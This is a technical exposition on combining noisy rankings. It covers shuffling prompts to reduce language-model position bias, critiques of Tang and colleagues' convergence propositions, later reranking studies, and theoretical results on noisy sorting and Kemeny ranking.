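Mao and colleagues needed about 20 workers to get 20 rankings of the same items. A language model can rank the same list any number of times, but its answer often depends on the order in which the prompt lists the items, which researchers call position bias. For example, a model may overlook items in the middle of a long list. If the prompt always uses the same order, every ranking can contain the same mistake.

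Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, proposed a remedy called permutation self-consistency:

1. Shuffle the list m times at random, and have the model rank each shuffled list with the same instructions.
2. Return the Kemeny ranking of the m outputs.

If the model and the set of items are fixed, shuffling the items independently before each run makes the m rankings independent draws from one distribution, as the recovery theorem requires. Repeated runs with the same input order can't replace shuffling. *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy did not vary across five runs with the same order, while combining the rankings from two different orders improved it.

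Recovery depends on the pairwise probabilities p_ij as well as on independence. Tang and colleagues try to guarantee the right p_ij by assuming that part of every ranking is correct.

### Concordant subsets and the two propositions

A concordant subset is a set of items that a noisy ranking puts in their true relative order. If the true order is a, b, c, d, e, the ranking c, a, d, b, e has the concordant subsets {a, b, e} and {c, d, e}, among others. Tang and colleagues state two results about such rankings:

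- **Proposition 2.1.** Suppose the noisy rankings are independent and identically distributed, each has a uniformly random, non-empty concordant subset, and the remaining items are in random order. Then the Kemeny ranking is a consistent estimator of the true ranking.
- **Proposition 2.2.** Suppose the output of a language model has such a subset for every order of the input list. Then permutation self-consistency is a consistent estimator of the true ranking.

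They prove the second proposition by reducing it to the first, since the outputs for shuffled lists satisfy the conditions of Proposition 2.1.

The proof of Proposition 2.1 is the same as that of the recovery theorem, with δ in place of h. According to Tang and colleagues, each noisy ranking gets any given pair wrong with probability at most 1/2 − δ, for some δ > 0, because the concordant subset is non-empty and the other items are in random order. The proof then applies Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound as before.

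The rest of the argument is sound, so the proposition depends on whether δ is positive. Tang and colleagues assert that it is without calculating it.

### How many items have to be in order

To calculate it, we first have to decide what the assumption means. Suppose each noisy ranking keeps k of the n items in their true relative order, every set of k items is equally likely, and the other items land in random places among them. Let i and j be neighbours in the true order, with i first. There are three cases:

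- The subset contains both items, with probability k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)). Their order is then right.
- The subset contains neither item. Their order is then right with probability 1/2.
- The subset contains only one of them. If i is the r-th of the k items, j lands in any of the k + 1 gaps around them with equal probability, so it comes after i with probability (k + 1 − r)/(k + 1). It is equally likely that j is in the subset in i's place, and then i lands before j with probability r/(k + 1). These two probabilities add up to 1, so the order is right half the time on average.

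Only the first case raises p_ij above 1/2. Pairs that are further apart in the true order have a larger margin than neighbours, so the smallest margin is

```
h = k(k − 1)/(2n(n − 1))
```

This is zero for k = 1. A single item can't be out of order with itself, so every ranking has a concordant subset of size one, and the assumption allows all n! rankings to be equally likely. No method can find the true order from such rankings. Requiring the subset to be non-empty is therefore not enough to justify the key step of the proof, but requiring it to have at least two items is.

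The assumption could also mean that the k items keep their exact positions, while the others fill the remaining n − k places at random. The first two cases are unchanged. In the third, the item outside the subset has a chance of 1/(n − k) of landing in its own true place, which puts the pair in the right order. If it lands elsewhere, the order is right half the time on average. This adds k/(n(n − 1)) to the margin, so

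```
h = k(k + 1)/(2n(n − 1))
```

One random item is now enough, because knowing that it is in exactly the right position gives the same h as knowing that two random items are in the right relative order.

One item is enough in principle, but the sample sizes can be very large. For ten items and a failure probability of 5 per cent, the formula from the recovery theorem gives these numbers of rankings:

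| k | k items keep their relative order | k items keep their exact positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no number is enough | 27,550 |
| 2 | 27,550 | 3,062 |
| 3 | 3,062 | 766 |
| 5 | 276 | 123 |
| 8 | 36 | 22 |

As before, these numbers are higher than necessary. By a normal approximation, about 13,000 rankings are enough for k = 2 in the middle column, and about 130 for k = 5. But 13,000 runs of a language model are still far too many for sorting ten items, so the proposition has little practical value for small subsets even when it is true.

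The proposition holds as stated if "uniformly random" means that all 2^n − 1 non-empty subsets are equally likely. Most rankings then have a large concordant subset. When the items in the subset keep only their relative order, h is half the probability that the subset contains a given pair of true neighbours. About a quarter of all subsets contain both items, so h is slightly more than 1/8 for any n. For ten items, 218 rankings are enough. More generally, the proposition holds if there is a positive probability that the subset has at least two items, all sets of the same size are equally likely, and the remaining items are placed at random.

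### Two counterexamples

The random choice of the subset matters as well as its size. Let the true order be a, b, c, and suppose every noisy ranking has a before b, while c lands at random before, between or after them. The three possible rankings are c, a, b; a, c, b; and a, b, c, with probability 1/3 each. Every ranking has two of the three items in the right order, yet

```
p_ab = 1,   p_ac = 2/3,   p_bc = 1/3
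```

The majorities therefore give the order a, c, b, which is also the Kemeny ranking. Item c usually comes before b because two of its three possible places are before b.

The remaining items also have to be in random order. In their introduction, Tang and colleagues write that their method recovers the true ranking under arbitrary noise, given enough rankings and "at least one correctly ordered pair in each observation". Suppose the true order is a, b, c, and the noisy rankings are c, a, b and b, c, a, with probability 1/2 each. The first has one correctly ordered pair, a and b, and the second has one, b and c. But both put c before a, and each of the other two pairs is right only half the time.

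The true order a, b, c is never a Kemeny ranking of such data, however many rankings there are. It disagrees with each noisy ranking on two pairs, so its total distance from m rankings is 2m. The reverse order, c, b, a, disagrees with each on only one pair, so its total distance is m. The Kemeny ranking is the more common of the two noisy rankings. If they are equally common, both tie with c, b, a.

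### What shuffling can and cannot remove

As worded, Proposition 2.2 doesn't explain why we should shuffle. It assumes the concordant subset is uniformly random for every input order, so a model that produced a new random ranking each time would satisfy Proposition 2.1 without any shuffling. The more interesting case is a model that is accurate only at certain positions in the list.

Suppose a model puts the first two items of a three-item list in the right relative order and the third in a random place. If the prompt always lists a, b, c, we get the first counterexample, and the Kemeny ranking converges to a, c, b. If we shuffle the list for each ranking, the randomly placed item is no longer always c. The concordant subset is then a uniformly random pair, so h is 1/6, and 74 rankings are enough for a 95 per cent chance of recovering the true order.

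Now suppose the model can compare a and b but has no information about c, and puts c in a random place regardless of where the prompt lists it. The rankings have the same distribution as in the first counterexample, but shuffling the list doesn't change that distribution. The Kemeny ranking still converges to a, c, b, because the error depends on the item c itself and not on its place in the list.

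Most models probably make both kinds of error. Suppose that i is truly before j, and that without position bias a model would put i first with odds of 3 to 2. Suppose also that coming earlier in the list multiplies an item's odds by six. If the prompt lists i first, the odds become 9 to 1 and the model is right with probability 0.9. If it lists j first, the odds become 1 to 4 and the probability is 0.2. Always listing j first therefore leads to a wrong majority. In a shuffled list, each item comes first half the time, so p_ij is the average, 0.55.

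With enough rankings, the majority now orders this pair correctly. But position bias has reduced the pair's margin from 0.1 to 0.05, so we need about four times as many rankings to order it equally reliably. In the extreme case, where a model always returns the list in its input order, shuffling makes the rankings completely random, which removes the bias but leaves no information about the true order.

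If the model's odds instead favor the wrong order, 3 to 2 for j, the same calculation gives p_ij = 0.45. More shuffles then make a wrong majority more likely.

*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit in terms of scores. A model's score for an item is the item's average score over all list orders plus a remainder that depends on the order. Averaging over shuffles reduces only the remainder, so it doesn't correct errors in the order-averaged scores.

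*SortBench* (Herbold, 2025), a test of how well language models sort lists, reports one such error. When asked to sort number words alphabetically, OpenAI's o3-mini often converted the words to integers and sorted those. The alphabetical order of "one", "two" and "three" is "one", "three", "two", so a model that sorts by value puts the last two words in the wrong order however we shuffle the list.

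### The experiments of 2023

Tang and colleagues tested their method on seven language models of the time, using three sorting tasks with 100 lists each:

- **MathSort**: put ten arithmetic expressions, such as 2 − 9 and 6 * 5, in order of value.
- **WordSort**: put ten English words in alphabetical order. Five of the words are consecutive in the dictionary, which makes them harder to sort.
- **GSM8KSort**: put the scrambled sentences of a mathematics problem in a logical order.

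They combined m = 20 rankings of each list and measured the Kendall tau correlation between the result and the true order. This correlation is 1 minus twice the share of pairs in the wrong order. The score is the correlation times 100, so a perfect ranking scores 100 and a random one scores 0 on average. The table compares the median score of 20 single runs with the score of the combined ranking for four of the models.

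| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA 2 (70B) | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathSort | 83.5 → 89.6 | 64.0 → 75.2 | 27.9 → 31.3 | 34.7 → 52.9 |
| WordSort | 89.9 → 92.0 | 85.9 → 88.1 | 74.6 → 81.0 | 55.3 → 74.2 |
| GSM8KSort | 88.4 → 90.5 | 82.1 → 88.4 | 61.1 → 71.2 | 46.7 → 65.3 |

Scores rose for all seven models on all three tasks. On MathSort, the average number of pairs GPT-4 put in the wrong order fell from about 3.7 to 2.3 out of the 45 pairs in each list.

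Tang and colleagues also tested the method on passage reranking, in which a model reorders the passages a search engine finds for a query, putting the most relevant first. They measured quality by nDCG@10, a standard score for the relevance and order of the first ten results. The combined ranking beat ordinary runs in 13 of 16 settings. Where they had made three ordinary runs, they counted a gain only if the combined ranking beat the best of them. Two of the exceptions involved RankVicuna, a model whose training had included shuffled lists, so there was less position bias to remove.

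To look for position bias directly, they counted how often a model reversed the order of two passages in the prompt. If position didn't matter, this rate would be about the same for every pair of positions. GPT-3.5 reversed pairs in the middle of the list more often than pairs at either end, while GPT-4 reversed pairs near the end more often than pairs near the start. Since the two models have different biases, we can't correct for position bias in general by always putting the important items in the same part of the list.

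A supplementary experiment by Tang and colleagues shows that it matters where we shuffle. A list of 100 passages doesn't fit into one prompt, so the model ranks one window of passages at a time, moving from the back of the list to the front, and the shuffling happens only within each window. Tang and colleagues tried two starting orders, the search engine's and its reverse. The table gives GPT-4's nDCG@10 scores on one of the two test sets, on a scale of 0 to 100.

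| Method | Search engine's order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| 20 passages in one prompt, single run | 60.9 | 64.0 |
| 20 passages in one prompt, shuffled and combined | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| 100 passages in windows, single run | 75.0 | 67.8 |
| 100 passages in windows, shuffled and combined | 75.7 | 69.6 |

With one prompt, the combined results are nearly the same for both starting orders, as expected, because the shuffle erases the starting order. With windows, reversing the order still lowers the score by six points, because the windows determine which passages the model compares, and shuffling inside them doesn't change that.

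### Five rankings, or Borda's rule

On average, combining five rankings gave 67 per cent of the improvement from combining twenty, and adding more helped much less after the first five to ten. These figures describe average scores, not the chance of recovering the whole order. When only a few pairs are close to even, five rankings can correct most of the errors on the easier pairs, but correcting the last errors may take hundreds more rankings.

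Kemeny's rule did slightly better than Borda's on the same rankings, by an average of 0.39 points for GPT-3.5 and 0.42 points for GPT-4. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because the Kemeny ranking is theoretically optimal. But it is the optimal guess at the true order only when the noise is suitable, as in the Mallows model, and they didn't test whether the language models' errors follow that pattern.

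Combining the rankings made much more difference than the choice of rule. On MathSort, GPT-4's score rose by 5.7 points with Borda's rule and by 6.1 points with Kemeny's. Either rule would be a reasonable choice here. Computing the Kemeny ranking took less than 0.05 seconds of processor time for lists of this length, so speed is no reason to avoid it.

### What a score short of 100 can show

If h is positive for every list, the combined score must approach 100 as m grows. GPT-4 reached only 89.6 on MathSort, which could be because h was zero or negative for some lists or because twenty rankings were too few. If p_ij is 0.55 for some pair, a majority vote of twenty rankings gets that pair wrong 25 per cent of the time and ties another 16 per cent of the time.

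The score does rule out a simple version of the random-subset assumption. Suppose that in every run GPT-4 put nine of the ten expressions, chosen at random, in the right relative order and the tenth in a random place. A single run would score about 85 on average, close to the 83.5 that Tang and colleagues observed. But h would be 0.4, and combining twenty rankings would recover the entire true order in more than 99.9 per cent of lists, so the combined score would be almost exactly 100. The real errors must therefore have been less random than this, or much more common in some lists than in others.

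Two explanations fit the results:

- **Some lists or pairs were very hard, but p_ij was still above 1/2.** If GPT-4's rankings of one list in ten were almost random, the combined score would stay near 90 even if the method recovered all the other lists. More rankings would eventually raise it to 100.
- **GPT-4 got some pairs wrong in most list orders.** More rankings would then make these errors permanent.

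The levelling-off after five to ten rankings fits both explanations, because the easy errors disappear first in either case. To tell them apart, we could shuffle the same list several hundred times and check, for each pair, whether the share of rankings with the right order settles above or below 1/2. Twenty rankings are too few for this. A pair with p_ij exactly 1/2 has a 2 per cent chance of being in the wrong order in at least 15 of the 20, and 100 lists of ten items contain 4,500 pairs, so some could look this wrong by chance.

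A low score can also occur because the true order is not unique. The sentences of a mathematics problem can sometimes go in more than one logical order, but the test accepts only the original. Tang and colleagues say that no two expressions in a MathSort list have the same value, but the example list they print contains 3/5 twice, so it has no single correct order. The problem is greater in passage reranking, because many passages are equally relevant or equally irrelevant. Reranking tests can show that the results improved, but not that the method converges to a true ranking.

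### Order bias in newer models

Sorting ten short items is no longer a demanding test. In Herbold's experiments, o3-mini scored 0.997 out of 1 for sorting ordinary numbers and words in lists of up to 256 items. The score averages the share of all pairs in the right order and the share of neighbouring pairs in the right order. The models' more common problem with long lists was dropping or adding items. Shuffling doesn't address this directly, and the usual form of Kemeny's rule assumes that every ranking contains every item.

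In reranking, position bias now varies widely between models. Gruber (2026), in *Decision Models as Rerankers*, tested decision models, a new class of models that choose among options and give each a probability instead of writing text. He asked them which of up to 100 passages was most relevant to a scientific claim, and ranked the passages by probability. The table gives nDCG@10 (from 0 to 1) with the passages listed in the search engine's order and in random order. The search engine alone scored 0.679.

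| Model | Search engine's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Decision 1 | 0.800 | 0.803 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.782 | 0.793 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.3 | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 0.787 | 0.657 |
| Drex Max v1.1 | 0.525 | 0.180 |

For the top two models, the list order made no measurable difference, so there was little average bias for shuffling to remove. The other three lost accuracy when Gruber shuffled the list. This suggests a drawback of permutation self-consistency that the theory leaves out. A search engine's order contains evidence about relevance, and shuffling discards it. When Gruber used questions for which the search engine's order was poor, shuffling made much less difference. *ResRank* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different kind of reranker. Reversing the search order lowered scores by more than 6 points on average, and a random order scored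 between the original and reversed orders.

Gruber used only one random order per query, so his results measure position bias but don't test whether combining several orders would reduce it. Combining many shuffled runs could be more accurate than a single run in the search engine's order, but for a model like Drex Max v1.1, each shuffled run would be much less accurate to begin with.

The clearest evidence that shuffling can help newer models comes from *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, by Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026). They had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 pick the most factually reliable of four answers to each of 300 questions. They combined the results from seven list orders, using a weighted average of the model's scores, the Borda count, the frequency of first places and a small bonus for well-judged caution. As a control, they ran one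 order seven times. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model chose the best answer.

| Model | One run | Same order, seven runs | Seven different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.00 | 86.00 | 89.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.33 | 86.67 | 88.00 |

Repeating one order gave almost no improvement, so the gain came from varying the order and not from the extra runs. When Huang and colleagues averaged three such experiments, the accuracies rose to 91.33 and 89.67 per cent. The gain for Claude is less certain, because only 24 of the 300 results changed, 17 for the better and 7 for the worse.

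Huang and colleagues motivate their method with a Hoeffding bound for a majority vote, and warn that errors in different orders are probably correlated. For a single question with freshly drawn random orders, the runs are independent. But on some questions the model gives the same wrong answer in most orders, so the vote converges to that answer. As we add orders, the average accuracy over many questions levels off below 100 per cent.

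Combining shuffles also helped in a larger test by Frohmann and colleagues. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to score passages in 18 collections. Averaging the scores over ten shuffles raised nDCG@10 from 0.370 to 0.465. However, the model scored 100 passages in groups of 20. Spreading the search results evenly over the groups raised nDCG@10 to 0.422 without extra runs. More than half of the gain may therefore come from mixing the groups rather than from removing position bias within them.

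The rankings were still far from convergence after ten shuffles. Two single runs in different orders disagreed on about 30 per cent of pairs, and two separate averages of ten runs disagreed on 18 per cent. Many of these pairs may be equally relevant passages, which have no true order. GPT-5.4 was more accurate than the small model, but list order still affected its scores. When Frohmann and colleagues used those scores to choose a preferred and a rejected answer, the chosen pair differed between two list orders 49 per cent of the time.

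### Stable rankings and correct rankings

Shuffled runs that agree more closely after we combine them are not necessarily closer to the truth. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, tested this with three open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, which ranked lists of 25 films or books for a user. They ran each method on 20 shuffles of every list and computed an approximate Kemeny ranking of the outputs. An ordinary run disagreed with this ranking on 10 to 14 per cent of pairs on average.

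Combining three shuffles by Borda's rule made the rankings more stable. The average correlation between rankings from different list orders rose from 0.58–0.70 to 0.72–0.80. But nDCG@5, which measures how well the top five items match what the users liked, changed by only −0.005 to +0.013. We would expect this if most of the remaining errors came from the items themselves rather than their positions in the list.

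Du (2026), in *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, found that combining rankings from several shuffles can make the result worse by an outside standard, which was whether popular and less popular items received visibility in proportion to their relevance. Du tested two 7-billion-parameter models that ranked recommendations. For both models, combining four shuffles by Borda's rule moved the rankings closer to this standard on one dataset, MovieLens, and further from it on another, KuaiRec.

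Du also asked whether the amount of disagreement between rankings from two list orders could predict when combining more rankings would help. It partly predicted how far the combined ranking would move, but not whether it would move towards the target. Disagreement between shuffles shows that position affects the ranking, but we need items whose true order we know to find out whether p_ij is above 1/2 for the correct order.

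These newer studies combine rankings by Borda's rule, by averaging scores or by similar methods, and none tests whether the Kemeny ranking recovers a complete true order. They therefore don't change the conclusion from the calculations that Tang and colleagues' convergence claim is true for random errors with a positive margin but false for errors that most list orders share.

There are now also ways to deal with position bias without shuffling. Frohmann and colleagues train a model to give the same scores in different list orders. One run of Qwen3-4B trained this way ranked about as well as averaging ten runs of the model without this training, with an nDCG@10 of 0.459 against 0.465. Gruber instead asks a separate yes-or-no question about each passage, so there is no list to shuffle. With this method, Drex Max v1.1 scored 0.793 on the scientific claims, compared with 0.525 when it saw all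 the passages at once.

*One Pass, Any Order* (2026), by Bito, Ren and He, changes how the model processes the list, so that its output is almost the same for every input order. A model that is fully independent of order produces the same ranking for every shuffle, so any mistakes come from how it judges the items.

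## One noisy comparison for each pair

In a football league where each team plays every other team once, each match compares one pair of teams, and the better team usually wins. *Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) uses this example to introduce data made up of pairwise comparisons instead of full orderings. There is one comparison for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each comparison is right with probability p > 1/2, and errors on different pairs are independent.

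These are the judgments of one of Condorcet's voters, so h is p − 1/2 and m is 1. The Kemeny ranking is the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons (in a league, the order with the fewest upsets), and it is still the maximum likelihood estimate. Here n grows while m stays at 1, whereas until now n was fixed and m grew. The number of comparisons grows like n², but any two neighbours in the true order are still compared directly only once.

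The comparisons may form cycles. At p = 0.9, any three items form a cycle with probability p(1 − p) = 0.09. Ten items contain 120 sets of three, and on average about 11 of these sets form cycles. All 45 comparisons fit a single order only about 2.5 per cent of the time.

### Why exact recovery fails

We saw earlier that if the majority is wrong about two neighbours in the true order, swapping them gives a better ranking. Here a single comparison decides each majority, so the true order can be a Kemeny ranking only if all n − 1 comparisons between neighbours are right. These are independent, so

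```
probability of exact recovery ≤ p^(n − 1)
```

| Items | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 91% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 61% | 95% |
| 1,000 | below 10^−45 | 0.004% | 37% |

For any fixed p below 1, the bound tends to 0 as the list gets longer. To keep a good chance of exact recovery, the error rate 1 − p must shrink at least as fast as 1/n. Making distant pairs easier to compare doesn't help, because the bound depends only on neighbouring pairs.

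This limit applies to other methods too. Kemeny's rule is the maximum likelihood estimate and treats all items alike, so no method has a better worst case. The same is true under Mallows noise.

Wrong comparisons between distant items do much less damage. Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, give a formula for the effect of a single wrong answer on a maximum likelihood estimate. For orders, it gives three cases:

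- If the two items are neighbours, the estimate has exactly one wrong pair.
- If they are two places apart, the wrong answer creates a cycle of three, and three orders tie. One is the true order and the other two each have two wrong pairs, so the average is 4/3.
- If they are further apart, the other comparisons outvote the error and the estimate is the true order.

With ten items and a very small error rate, the average number of wrong pairs in the Kemeny ranking is therefore about 9 + 8 · 4/3 ≈ 19.7 times the error rate, compared with 45 times in the raw comparisons. The advantage is larger for longer lists, because the number of nearby pairs grows like n while the total number of pairs grows like n².

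### Approximate recovery

Although the exact order is out of reach, the Kemeny ranking stays close to it. Braverman and Mossel assume independent comparisons, each right with probability at least 1/2 + h for a fixed positive h. An item's displacement is the number of places between its position in the estimate and its true position. They prove that, except with probability of order n^−β, every Kemeny ranking satisfies two bounds:

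```
sum of all displacements ≤ c1 · n
largest displacement     ≤ c2 · log n
```

The constants depend on h and on β, which can be any positive number. The average item is therefore off by a bounded number of places, no matter how long the list is. In a random order, it would be off by about n/3 places.

A ranking s with d wrong pairs can do as well as the true order only if at least half of the d comparisons on those pairs are wrong, which has probability at most (4p(1 − p))^(d/2), or 0.6^d at p = 0.9. The proof of the first bound multiplies this probability by the number of such rankings. We can build s by inserting the items in their true order and moving each new item up past zero or more earlier ones, for a total of d moves. There are at most C(n + d − 2, d) ways to divide these moves among the n − 1 items after the first, so there are at most that many rankings with d wrong pairs.

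When d is a large multiple of n, one more wrong pair multiplies this count by slightly more than 1 and the probability by 0.6. So the expected number of very wrong rankings that match the true order's score is tiny. A bound based on all n! rankings would leave an extra factor of log n.

For 1,000 items and p = 0.9, this calculation shows that the Kemeny ranking almost certainly has fewer than 5,500 wrong pairs. That is 1.1 per cent of the 499,500 pairs, although about 10 per cent of the comparisons are wrong. The actual number is probably much lower, but it can't be close to zero. Even if we knew the whole order except which of two neighbours came first, we would have to rely on their one comparison, which is wrong with probability 1 − p. Every method therefore gets at least (n − 1)(1 − p) pairs wrong when averaged over all true orders, which is about 100 here.

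For the second bound, suppose a Kemeny ranking puts an item m places from its true position. Moving it back can't reduce the number of contradicted comparisons. If the items it passed are mostly the ones that belong there, about half of its comparisons with them must be wrong, and the probability of this falls exponentially with m. There are fewer than n² combinations of an item and a wrong position, so such displacements are unlikely once m is a large multiple of log n.

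The other possibility is that many items from elsewhere have moved into the same stretch of the list. Their displacements would then add up to something like the square of the stretch's length. But the first bound also applies to each long enough stretch, and it limits the total displacement there to an amount proportional to the length.

The constants in this second argument are very large. At p = 0.9, the proof gives a c2 of more than 800,000 (with logarithms to base 2), so the bound on the largest displacement exceeds the length of the list for lists of fewer than about 20 million items. The theorem describes how the error grows, but it can't be used to predict the largest error in a real league.

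Braverman and Mossel (2009), in *Sorting from Noisy Information*, extend both bounds to comparisons that give more information than a win or a loss, such as the score of a match. Each comparison is then weighted by the logarithm of the ratio between the result's probabilities under the two possible orders of the items. The order with the highest total is again the maximum likelihood estimate.

### Finding the order

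Computer scientists call the problem of finding this order the feedback arc set problem for tournaments. It is NP-hard in the worst case, but data from this noise model are easier, because the Kemeny ranking is close to the truth. Braverman and Mossel's algorithm adds the items one at a time in random order:

1. Keep a Kemeny ranking of the items added so far, divided into blocks whose length is a multiple of log n.
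2. Compare the new item with every item in a block and take the majority. This places it within a few blocks of its true position.
3. Every item is now within some distance k of its place in the new Kemeny ranking, where k is of order log n. Find that ranking by repeatedly dividing the list in half. Only items near a dividing line can belong on either side of it, so the search takes time of order n² · 2^(6k).

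Since k is a multiple of log n, 2^(6k) is a power of n, and the whole algorithm runs in polynomial time with high probability. The exponent is far too large for practical use. In *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) calculate from the original analysis that it is roughly 110,525/(2h)^4, or about 270,000 at p = 0.9.

Their own algorithm, RiffleSort, runs in O(n log n) time. It inserts items in batches, doubling the list each time, and reorders items locally after each batch to correct errors introduced by the insertions. If all comparisons are equally accurate and p is above 3/4, its output satisfies displacement bounds of the same order as the Kemeny ranking's, with high probability. RiffleSort doesn't find the Kemeny ranking, but this makes little difference when the goal is to estimate the true order.

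Geissmann and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve the order of magnitude of either bound. Braverman and Mossel's abstracts already describe the displacements as exactly of order n and log n, but the theorems themselves give only upper bounds. The key step in the newer proof is that any method puts two items k places apart in the wrong order with probability at least

```
(1/2) · ((1 − p)/p)^(2k − 1)
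```

If we exchange two items k places apart, together with all their results, an algorithm cannot distinguish the new data from the old, and only 2k − 1 comparisons change between right and wrong. At p = 0.9 the bound is 5.6 per cent for neighbours and 0.07 per cent for items two places apart. The bound falls so quickly with distance that large errors are rare for any one pair, but a long list has many pairs in which one could occur.

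### Repeating each comparison

Comparing each pair m times with independent errors is equivalent to having m of Condorcet's voters. By the recovery theorem, m = 2·ln(n)/h² comparisons per pair keep the chance of a wrong Kemeny ranking below 1/(2n²), so on the order of log n repeats per pair restore exact recovery. A smaller order of repeats is not enough, because the majorities on all n − 1 neighbouring pairs have to be right.

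Repeating a comparison helps only if the new answer adds information. Geissmann and colleagues study persistent errors, where asking about the same pair again always gives the same answer. With such errors, we can recover the true order at best approximately.

Comparing every pair equally often is also wasteful, since most pairs are easy to order from other results. If each comparison can be chosen after seeing the earlier ones, we can run an ordinary sorting algorithm and repeat each of its comparisons about log n times, for a total of order n·log² n. Better methods need only order n·log n. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) gives the exact leading constant, which is about 2.28 (with logarithms to base 2) at p = 0.9. For 1,000 items, this comes to about 23,000 comparisons. Comparing every pair once takes 499,500 and has almost no chance of giving the exact order, because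 it compares each close pair only once.

Noise increases the number of comparisons needed by more when many items are equal. According to *Recovering Assignments with One-Sided Noise* (2026), sorting a list of n zeros and ones takes on the order of n comparisons without noise but at least on the order of n·log n with it.

### Ranking by number of wins

Ranking a league by wins amounts to Borda's rule. When every comparison is correct with probability p, the expected number of wins falls by 2p − 1 with each place in the true order, as before, but the standard deviation of an item's wins is √((n − 1)p(1 − p)), which grows with the length of the list. At p = 0.9, one standard deviation corresponds to about 12 places in a list of 1,000 and about 119 places in a list of 100,000. In the longer list, ranking by wins puts the average item about 95 places from its true position, while by the calculation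 above the Kemeny ranking's average displacement is at most 11 places.

This is very different from the Mallows model. Braverman and Mossel point out that a single Mallows ranking has every item within order log n of its true position, and its first item is the true best with a probability that doesn't shrink as n grows. With independent comparisons, the best item has the most wins with probability only about 1/√n. The only difference between the models is that the Mallows model discards data with cycles, which for a long list removes nearly everything except unusually accurate data.

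Counting wins also needs many more repeats to recover the exact order. The table gives the number of comparisons per pair needed for a 95 per cent chance of exact recovery at p = 0.9. The Kemeny column gives upper limits, calculated from exact binomial probabilities with odd numbers of repeats. The last column uses a normal approximation.

| Items | Enough for Kemeny | Needed for counting wins |
|---|---|---|
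| 10 | 9 | about 18 |
| 100 | 19 | about 300 |
| 1,000 | 27 | about 4,300 |

Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, nevertheless prove that counting wins is optimal up to constant factors. Their assumptions are different. They place no conditions on the pairwise probabilities and define the true order by each item's score, its average probability of beating a randomly chosen item. If each pair has m possible comparisons and each takes place with probability f, counting wins recovers the whole order with probability at least 1 − n^−13, provided that neighbouring scores differ by at least

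```
8 · √( ln(n) / (n·f·m) )
```

They also prove that no method can succeed for all sets of probabilities whose score gaps are much smaller than this. With equal accuracy, neighbouring scores differ by only 2h/n, so the condition requires on the order of n·log(n)/h² comparisons of each pair. Kemeny's rule needs only order log(n)/h², which doesn't contradict the proof because equal accuracy is a special case. Neighbours then have nearly equal scores, but their direct comparison still favours the better one with probability p. Kemeny's rule uses that comparison directly, whereas counting wins adds it to each item's n − 2 other comparisons.

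Outside this special case, the score order can differ from the order of the pairwise majorities, as it does for the eleven-ranking distribution from the first section. In such cases, the right method depends on what we mean by the true order.

### Missing comparisons and weak signals

A large league may not have time for every match. Mao, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting*, ask how the error grows if we observe each comparison only with probability f. They assume that every comparison is right with probability at least 1/2 + h, where h may be small but must stay a fixed distance below 1/2. For the best possible method, the expected number of wrong pairs in the worst case is of order

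```
n/(f·h²), but never more than order n²
```

With f = 1 and fixed h, this rate is of order n, as in Braverman and Mossel's theorem. Observing half of the comparisons roughly doubles the error, and halving h multiplies it by four. If we instead draw N pairs at random, possibly with repeats, the rate is n³/(N·h²), provided N is no larger than about the number of distinct pairs. When each pair has many independent comparisons, the error falls exponentially with the number of repeats.

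The upper bound is for a variant of Kemeny's rule that searches only a widely spaced subset of the rankings. For the full Kemeny ranking, their proof gives an extra factor of log(1/(f·h)), and they leave open whether the error actually includes this factor. Neither search is practical, so they also give a fast method, which starts by counting wins and then recounts in stages. Once two items' scores are far enough apart, it replaces their noisy comparison with an estimated win probability, so that only comparisons between items with close scores still add noise. Its error is within a factor of about log(n)·log(log(n)) of the best rate, but the proof assumes that all pairs are equally accurate, h doesn't shrink, and N is at least a large multiple of n·log(n).

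In *Inference of rankings planted in random tournaments*, Kunisky, Spielman and Yu (2024) keep all the comparisons, again equally accurate, but let h shrink as n grows. If h is much larger than 1/√n, ranking items by their number of wins makes the share of wrongly ordered pairs tend to 0. If h is much smaller than 1/√n, no method does noticeably better than guessing. For 10,000 items, the dividing line is around h = 0.01, or p = 0.51.

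Above that line, ranking by wins also agrees with nearly as many comparisons as the Kemeny ranking does. The ratio of their scores, measured as agreements minus contradictions, tends to 1. This is consistent with the large displacements above. With fixed h, ranking by wins contradicts on the order of n^(3/2) more comparisons than the Kemeny ranking does, which is a lot for a list of n items but a vanishing share of the total, which is of order n². Counting wins is therefore good enough for a rough order of a long list, but Kemeny's rule is worth the extra computation when the order of nearby items matters.

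Detecting that a true order exists is easier than finding it. Kunisky and colleagues prove that detection is possible once h is much larger than n^(−3/4), or about 0.001 for 10,000 items. The test checks whether the items' win counts vary more than they would if every match were a coin toss. When h is between n^(−3/4) and n^(−1/2), we can detect an order but can't estimate it. Geissmann and colleagues mistakenly cite n^(−3/4) as the threshold for recovering the correct ranking.

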